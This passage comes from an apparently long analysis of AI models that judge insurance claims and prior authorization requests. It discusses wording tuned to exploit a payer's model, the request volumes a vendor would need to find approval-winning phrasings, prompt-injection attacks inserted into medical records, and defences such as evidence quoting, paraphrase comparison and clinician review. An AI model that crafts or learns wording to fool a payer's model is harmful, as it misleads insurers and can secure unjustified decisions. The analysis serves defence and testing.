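Ambient scribes could make the sorting easier. Trilliant Health points out that they create a digital record of every visit, which an auditor could compare with the note and the claim. The comparison would reveal any symptom in the note that nobody mentioned during the visit. This would work only if the vendor kept the recording and the insurer had a right to hear it. It would not cover diagnoses that coding software found later in old records.

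### Wording tuned to a payer's model

Finlayson and colleagues warned in 2019 of rewording that preserves meaning, but the billing studies were not designed to detect it. Trilliant Health used claims, which contain no notes. Wennberg and colleagues also used claims, except in the one audit. The Peterson workshop gathered the views of executives. None of them documents a case in which a provider tuned the wording of a note against a payer's model. To confirm such a case, an investigator would need a vendor's internal records, or several versions of the same note with the payer's decision on each.

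Such tuning now seems likely. In 2019, a doctor who wanted to try different wordings had to write them, but software can now draft a justification with almost no effort. Participants in the Peterson workshop already worried that AI-written justifications could raise approval rates. Trilliant Health calls it "elementary" to compare a scribe's output with a payer's documentation requirements and look for a match. It means an open and honest comparison, but the same software could search for wording that gets a better decision than the facts support.

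Insurers are also answering requests faster. A federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of payer to accept electronic requests through a standard interface by January 2027. More than 50 insurers have promised to answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests in real time by then. A black-box attacker could soon get each answer in seconds instead of days.

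Nobody would need to resubmit the same patient's request, either. A vendor could compare wordings across many patients. Payers initially deny about one request in ten, so suppose that 90 percent of requests succeed with the usual wording and 92 percent with another. The number needed to detect the difference, with an 80 percent chance of success and the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, is

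requests per wording ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.90 and p₂ is 0.92, which gives about 3,200 requests for each wording. A practice that sends 40 requests a week would need about three years to collect both sets, while a vendor that handles 10,000 a week would need less than a week. Differences between payers and treatments would lengthen both times.

This could happen without the vendor or anyone else intending it. Mello and colleagues note that some models learn from the outputs that users accept. A drafting tool that similarly learned from payers' approvals would drift towards whatever wording gets approved, whether that wording states the facts more clearly or exploits a weakness in the payer's model. The text might read so fluently that the doctor who signed the note would notice nothing wrong.

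Some products bring the two sides closer together. Highmark, an insurer, and Abridge, which makes an ambient scribe, are developing a system that checks a request against the insurer's policy during the visit. If a doctor asks for 18 sessions of physiotherapy and the guideline supports 12, such a system can offer immediate approval of 12 and list what the doctor must document to get the rest. Openly telling providers what the payer wants to read helps patients whose records omit something true, but it also shows dishonest providers what to invent.

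Providers may have little reason to tune their wording, because they have easier ways to get paid. An additional diagnosis code can raise a hospital's payment without misleading a model. At fiscal 2026 Medicare rates, a major complication always adds $2,369 to the payment for a urinary tract infection stay, while wording that raises approvals of a $1,500 scan from 90 to 92 percent is worth an average of $30 per request. BCBSA attributes $653 million to secondary diagnoses, which suggests that a hospital seeking more money would turn to diagnosis codes first.

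Ordinary methods work for prior authorization as well. Many denials result from missing information, which a provider can supply. Optum reports that denials for that reason fell by 68 percent in its own pilot with Cleveland Clinic. Medicare Advantage members and their doctors appeal only 12 percent of denials but win 82 percent of those appeals, so a practice with software that writes appeals could gain more from sending them than from experimenting with synonyms. Such experiments are also hard to target, because most insurers don't disclose when they use a model to read requests. They would leave records too, and if any of the successful wordings turned out to be false, prosecutors could use those records to show what the company knew.

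Tuning seems unlikely in hospital and office billing, because the code sets the payment and the insurer's software often never receives the note. In prior authorization, however, no diagnosis code guarantees approval, and the criteria often depend on a doctor's description of pain or failed treatment, so the choice of words is part of the evidence. If tuning occurs at all, it is most likely in software that drafts these requests for thousands of doctors and learns which ones succeed.

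## 2026: testing models that judge claims, and the checks around them

Whether a drafting tool could find wording that wins approvals depends on how reliably the payer's model applies its criteria. Two 2026 studies measured that reliability, one on synthetic insurance claims and one on real prior authorization requests.

### From a single rule to a payout

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark from Fudan and Nanjing universities, breaks each of its 3,780 car, property and health insurance claims into a chain of smaller judgments. The most basic judgments apply atomic rules, which are single statements that the claim file makes true or false, such as "the illness began during the policy's waiting period". There are 86,656 of these judgments, about 23 per claim. They feed into three modules, which cover whether the contract and claimant are eligible, what happened and why, and whether the policy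 covers or excludes the loss. A claim is payable only if it passes all three.

In a worked medical example, the middle module is a logical formula:

event and causation = covered event AND expenses related, reasonable and necessary AND (outside the waiting period OR an exception applies)

The last step is to calculate the payment. The patient's bill is 24,000 yuan, of which the policy excludes 2,000 and another source has already paid 10,000. That leaves 12,000 yuan. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the patient receives 7,000.

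Claims experts defined the formulas, which give every file a known correct answer at each level. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the files. The team then asked six models about each rule, each module and the final decision. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Single rules | Every rule in a claim | Payout decision, all claims | Payout decision, critical illness | Payout decision, medical | Decision and amount, all claims |
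|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.5 | 36.9 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.6 | 32.0 | 79.3 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.1 | 26.5 | 77.5 | 83.9 | 71.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9 | 26.4 | 76.6 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 64.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.3 | 14.7 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5 | 15.0 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 65.1 | 47.5 |

Medical claims were the hardest type for all six models. All six also scored lowest on the event and causation module, at 70 to 76 percent. In the worked example, that module includes the question of whether the expenses were "reasonable and necessary", which is the closest thing in the benchmark to a prior authorization decision. The strongest models of late 2026 were not among the six.

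Small error rates add up over a whole claim. If GPT-5.6-Sol's mistakes were independent, it would get all 23 rules of a typical claim right with probability 0.955^23, or about 35 percent, close to the 36.9 percent in the table.

Four claims experts reviewed about a tenth of the material and made the correct payout decision 96.8 percent of the time. They got 94.0 percent of individual rules right, fewer than the best model, yet got every rule right in 92.5 percent of claims. These two rule scores can both be correct only if the experts got most of the rules wrong in the few claims where they made any mistake.

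The models answered each question in a separate request, without seeing their own earlier answers. In 2 to 5 percent of claims, a model judged every rule correctly and still got the payout decision wrong. A simple program that applied the formula to the model's rule answers would have decided those claims correctly. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a payer's system would perform if it computed its decision from the rules.

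### Changing one fact at a time

The claims form 375 families. Each family has a base claim and several variants, and in each variant the generator reversed the facts behind one rule and left unrelated facts alone. This gives 3,405 pairs and two measures:

sensitivity = share of judgments that change when the correct answer changes

invariance = share of judgments that stay the same when the correct answer stays the same

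| Model | Rules, sensitivity | Rules, invariance | Modules, sensitivity | Modules, invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 84.8% | 96.4% | 67.8% | 89.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 84.0% | 97.1% | 69.1% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 92.9% | 61.8% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.8% | 94.3% | 60.4% | 88.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 71.9% | 94.0% | 59.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.7% | 97.4% | 51.8% | 93.8% |

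Qwen3.5-27B was the steadiest model, partly because it was the least responsive. It missed almost half of the module changes it should have made.

Even when a model had judged a module correctly in the base claim, it failed to change that judgment when it should have 29 to 40 percent of the time. Models also made mistakes that did not show in the payout. In some pairs, the correct payout stayed the same and the model got it right both times, but at least one module should have changed. The model misjudged such a module in 27 to 68 percent of these pairs. Each model had only 111 to 147 such pairs, but the errors matter because a patient who receives the wrong reason for a refusal may appeal on the wrong point.

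### Nurses and an automated reviewer

The March 2026 study by Selvaraj and colleagues used real requests to Anterior's prior authorization software. The requests fell under 27 guidelines, five of which accounted for 63 percent of the cases. The table compares the system's recommendations with the nurses' decisions in all 7,166 cases.

| | Nurse approved | Nurse escalated |
|---|---|---|
| System approved | 2,901 | 230 |
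| System escalated | 203 | 3,832 |

The system's decisions differed from the nurses' in 6.0 percent of cases. The 230 false approvals are the errors more relevant to wording attacks. They made up 7.3 percent of the system's approvals, with no known attempt to mislead it. The study does not report whether the nurses could see the system's recommendation. If they could, their decisions may have matched the system's more often than they would have independently.

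The next table compares error rates between groups of patients. The study used the type of insurance plan as a stand-in for income.

| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −0.6 (−4.8 to 3.7) |
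| Lower and higher income | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | +0.1 (−2.6 to 2.8) |

Selvaraj and colleagues treated any difference under five points as negligible. That margin is generous for a system with a 6 percent error rate, because one group could have nearly twice the error rate of another and still pass. The results for sex and age fall well within the margin. The result for race is inconclusive, as Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge, because only 13 percent of the files recorded a patient's race and the interval extended beyond five points after adjustment for the guideline.

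Neither study tested rewording. Selvaraj and colleagues compared different patients, and every variant in InsClaimBench changes a fact. The closest either came was an InsClaimBench check in which a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote another set of claim files. Accuracy on the payout decision moved by no more than 1.1 points in any of 24 comparisons, but InsClaimBench does not report how many individual decisions changed.

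### Why a test needs two halves

A coverage model should change its decision when a relevant fact changes, but not when only the wording changes. In this invented example, a policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy before a scan, and two models read three versions of the same note.

| Version of the note | Correct decision | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Completed six weeks of physiotherapy" | Approve | Approve | Approve |
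| "Finished a six-week course of physical therapy" | Approve | Approve | Escalate |
| "Completed two weeks of physiotherapy" | Escalate | Approve | Escalate |

Model A ignores the length of treatment, but it would get a perfect score on a test that only reworded notes, as would any model that approved everything. Model B checks for a particular phrase and would get a perfect score on a test that only changed facts. A payer that used Model A would pay for scans outside its policy, and one that used Model B would delay scans for patients whose doctors use different wording.

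In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each, including whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the cases, although the 25 physicians who answered the same questions were often divided. This consistency settles neither half, because each repetition described the patient in the same words. A model this consistent could still behave like Model A or Model B.

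### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have put a coverage model through both halves. Such a test could run as follows.

1. Researchers collect requests for one service under a written coverage policy, including some that narrowly meet it and some that narrowly miss.
2. They write several rewordings of each note, and one version in which a decisive fact changes.
3. Clinicians confirm that each rewording states the same facts, and coders confirm that it leads to the same codes. Neither group sees the model's answers, and the researchers discard any version that either group disputes.
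4. The model reads every original note several times, to measure how often its answer changes by chance.
5. An attacker takes requests that fall short of the policy and that the model has escalated. The attacker may submit five of the checked rewordings for each, sees only "approve" or "escalate", and succeeds if the model approves.
6. Nurses decide the same requests, and no nurse sees two versions of one case.

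The fifth step needs a control, because five more readings of the same note may also produce an approval:

effect of the attack = share approved after five rewordings − share approved after five unchanged resubmissions

If unchanged resubmissions won approval for 2 percent of requests and reworded ones for 5 percent, the researchers would need about 585 requests in each group, according to the sample-size formula that applies to a vendor comparing two wordings. Anterior's nurses and software agreed on more than six times that many escalations, so a company of Anterior's size already has enough cases.

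The third step is the hardest. Because similarity scores can miss even a negation, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter filter for medical exam questions. It kept a rewording only if a model trained on logical inference found that each version followed from the other. A language model and a clinical expert then checked the result. Such software could discard bad rewordings with little effort, but the coders are still needed because it doesn't check against the coding rules. The clinicians also have to compare the facts directly because, as Gourabathina and colleagues conceded, matching decisions don't prove that two notes are equivalent.

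The nurses' answers would help explain any effect. If the model changes its decision and the nurses don't, the weakness is specific to the model. If both change their decisions, either the wording carried clinical information that the checkers missed, or people and models share a bias.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) provides a simulated insurer for such a test, in which AI agents take a request through policy checks, nurse review and physician review. The best of 30 set-ups completed 41.3 percent of the payer tasks. The tasks have many steps and a single failure counts against the whole task, so the score measures much more than how well the agents read notes. The models date from the first half of 2026.

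### Deciding rule by rule, with evidence

A payer can make its process harder to influence without waiting for this experiment. For example, it can require the model to answer each criterion separately and quote the sentence that supports each answer.

The best evidence that explicit criteria keep tone from swaying models comes from outside health care. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that compared customers' requests, including refunds and home insurance claims, with written criteria and a sheet of verified facts. All 130 of the main test requests lacked one required item and should have been denied. Arguments, emotional appeals and insults raised the rate of wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. A made-up fact that supplied the missing item raised it by 5.7 to 22.1 points when the models answered without extended reasoning. GPT-6.1-Sol approved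 none of the requests, but it had helped to select them.

So the criteria worked well against changes of tone but poorly against false statements. The models had verified facts to compare with the customer's claims, and an instruction to treat everything the customer wrote as unverified helped most of them. But in a prior authorization request, the doctor's note is often the only evidence, so the payer can't tell its model to disregard it.

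*Advancing Healthcare Automation* (Pandey, Amod and Shivang, 2024), from the company RISA Labs, describes an early version of this design for prior authorization. GPT-4's answers matched the majority view of three experienced reviewers on 86.2 percent of checklist items. The headline figure of 95.6 percent for the overall checklist is less informative because that test used randomly assigned answers to the items. It measured only how well the model combined them with AND, OR and NOT, which an ordinary program can do without error.

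This system always quotes an exact sentence from the record as evidence, so a reviewer can see that a criterion failed because a patient "insists" he did his exercises, and can overrule that result. But the model receives only the 20 sentences that the system selects as most similar to each criterion. If a rewording kept the decisive sentence out of those 20, no later step would have it.

A model can also quote a passage accurately and still misread it. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) required their software to cite evidence for every value it extracted from claims documents. They warn that this requirement cannot fully prevent coherent but incorrect readings.

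When a rewording changes the code, the result depends on how the payer writes its criteria. The choice between "urosepsis" and "sepsis" doesn't matter if a criterion is based on the patient's temperature and blood pressure, but it can still decide the case if the criterion requires a named diagnosis.

### Separating findings from judgments

A clinical note mixes observations, such as symptoms and test results, with interpretations, such as diagnoses and recommendations. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, used this distinction to defend medical AI systems against text that an attacker inserts into a record. Some inserted passages contained instructions for the model, and others imitated a specialist's opinion.

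The defence runs after the system makes its decision. A small model labels each sentence as an observation or an interpretation. A larger model checks whether any interpretation supports the decision. If one does, the larger model judges every interpretation against the observations alone, and the software deletes those that fail. The system then decides again.

On medical exam questions, the defence reduced the share of correct answers that an attack changed to the attacker's choice from 22–61 percent to 4–7 percent, depending on the system. It lowered accuracy without an attack by less than half a point, and the extra calls cost about $2 per 1,000 records at public prices. An attacker who could see the answer and rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27 to 35 percent of cases, compared with 54 to 84 percent without the defence.

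Sakib and colleagues did not test rewording, but their method should work on false diagnoses that the findings don't support. If a note records a normal temperature, pulse and blood count, the checker should reject "sepsis". If the patient does have sepsis, the findings support the diagnosis and the checker should leave it in. The method takes the observations as given, so it cannot catch an invented symptom or an altered laboratory value.

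The software would probably struggle with tone because it gives a whole sentence one label. The stigmatizing sentence about a patient "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" contains both a reported symptom and the writer's doubt. If the software labels the sentence an observation, the doubt stays in the record. If it labels the sentence an interpretation and the sentence fails the check, the pain score disappears.

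A defence that deletes text can also remove true information. On the hardest set of questions, one system scored 37 percent with the plain record, 83 percent when the record included a true expert note, and 52 percent after the defence filtered the record with the note. Prior authorization often depends on such notes, for example a specialist's opinion that an earlier treatment failed.

### Comparing reworded copies

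A payer could also have software write several neutral versions of each note, run the model on all of them, and send the request to a person if the answers differ. This check is aimed at attacks that reword a note without changing its meaning, because a phrase that exploits a quirk of the model will probably not appear in every version.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports such disagreements in diagnosis. Five models working alone changed 8.3 to 31.7 percent of their final diagnoses after the researchers paraphrased or repeated some of the evidence or added irrelevant text. Adding software that structures how the model handles evidence reduced this to 1.1 to 3.8 percent. A payer might therefore do better to combine a structured process with the comparison, since a model that changes its answers less often would raise fewer false alarms.

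The number of false alarms depends on how many requests are close calls. Suppose a tuned phrase has won an approval, and each neutral copy has a 90 percent chance of reversing it. If the copies behaved independently, three of them would expose the phrase 99.9 percent of the time. If an honest request had a 5 percent chance of getting a different answer on each copy, three copies would send it to a reviewer 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.95³).

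False statements pass this check because every copy repeats them. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) shows the difference between wording and content. One model rewrote parts of 300 hospital records and another summarised the results. Rewording copied notes made no detectable difference to how closely the summaries matched the doctor's own. In a separate test, both versions of a record contained the same reworded passage, but one also mentioned an extra diagnosis as a possibility. The extra diagnosis appeared in 24.6 percent of summaries when it was one that commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1 percent when it was not. A clinician who reviewed 24 of these additions thought only 14 were unsupported, so the rates of real errors are less certain.

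The copies also have to be faithful and neutral, and neutral rewriting did not work reliably in the Johns Hopkins experiment on stigmatizing language.

### Clinician review

A nurse or doctor can recognise a synonym that confused the model, and can tell when a change of code leaves the medical need unchanged. In InsClaimBench, experts got 96.8 percent of payout decisions right, compared with about 80 percent for the best model, which suggests that human review would also correct many ordinary errors. Review is less reliable when the wording changes a note's tone, because stigmatizing notes also influence human doctors. A reviewer who sees only the note is no better able than the model to spot an invented symptom, and needs test results, earlier claims or a call to the doctor.

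The reviewer should read the original record. Liu and colleagues found that the usual quality scores did not reflect the unsupported diagnoses in their summaries, so a reviewer who relied on a summary could accept such a diagnosis without warning.

A payer that reviewed only denials and escalations would miss requests approved because of their wording, so it would also have to audit approvals. If Anterior's client had checked a random tenth of the 3,131 approvals in the study, nurses would have read about 313 files and found about 23 they would have escalated. The payer could find more errors with the same effort by checking approvals whose reworded copies received a different answer.
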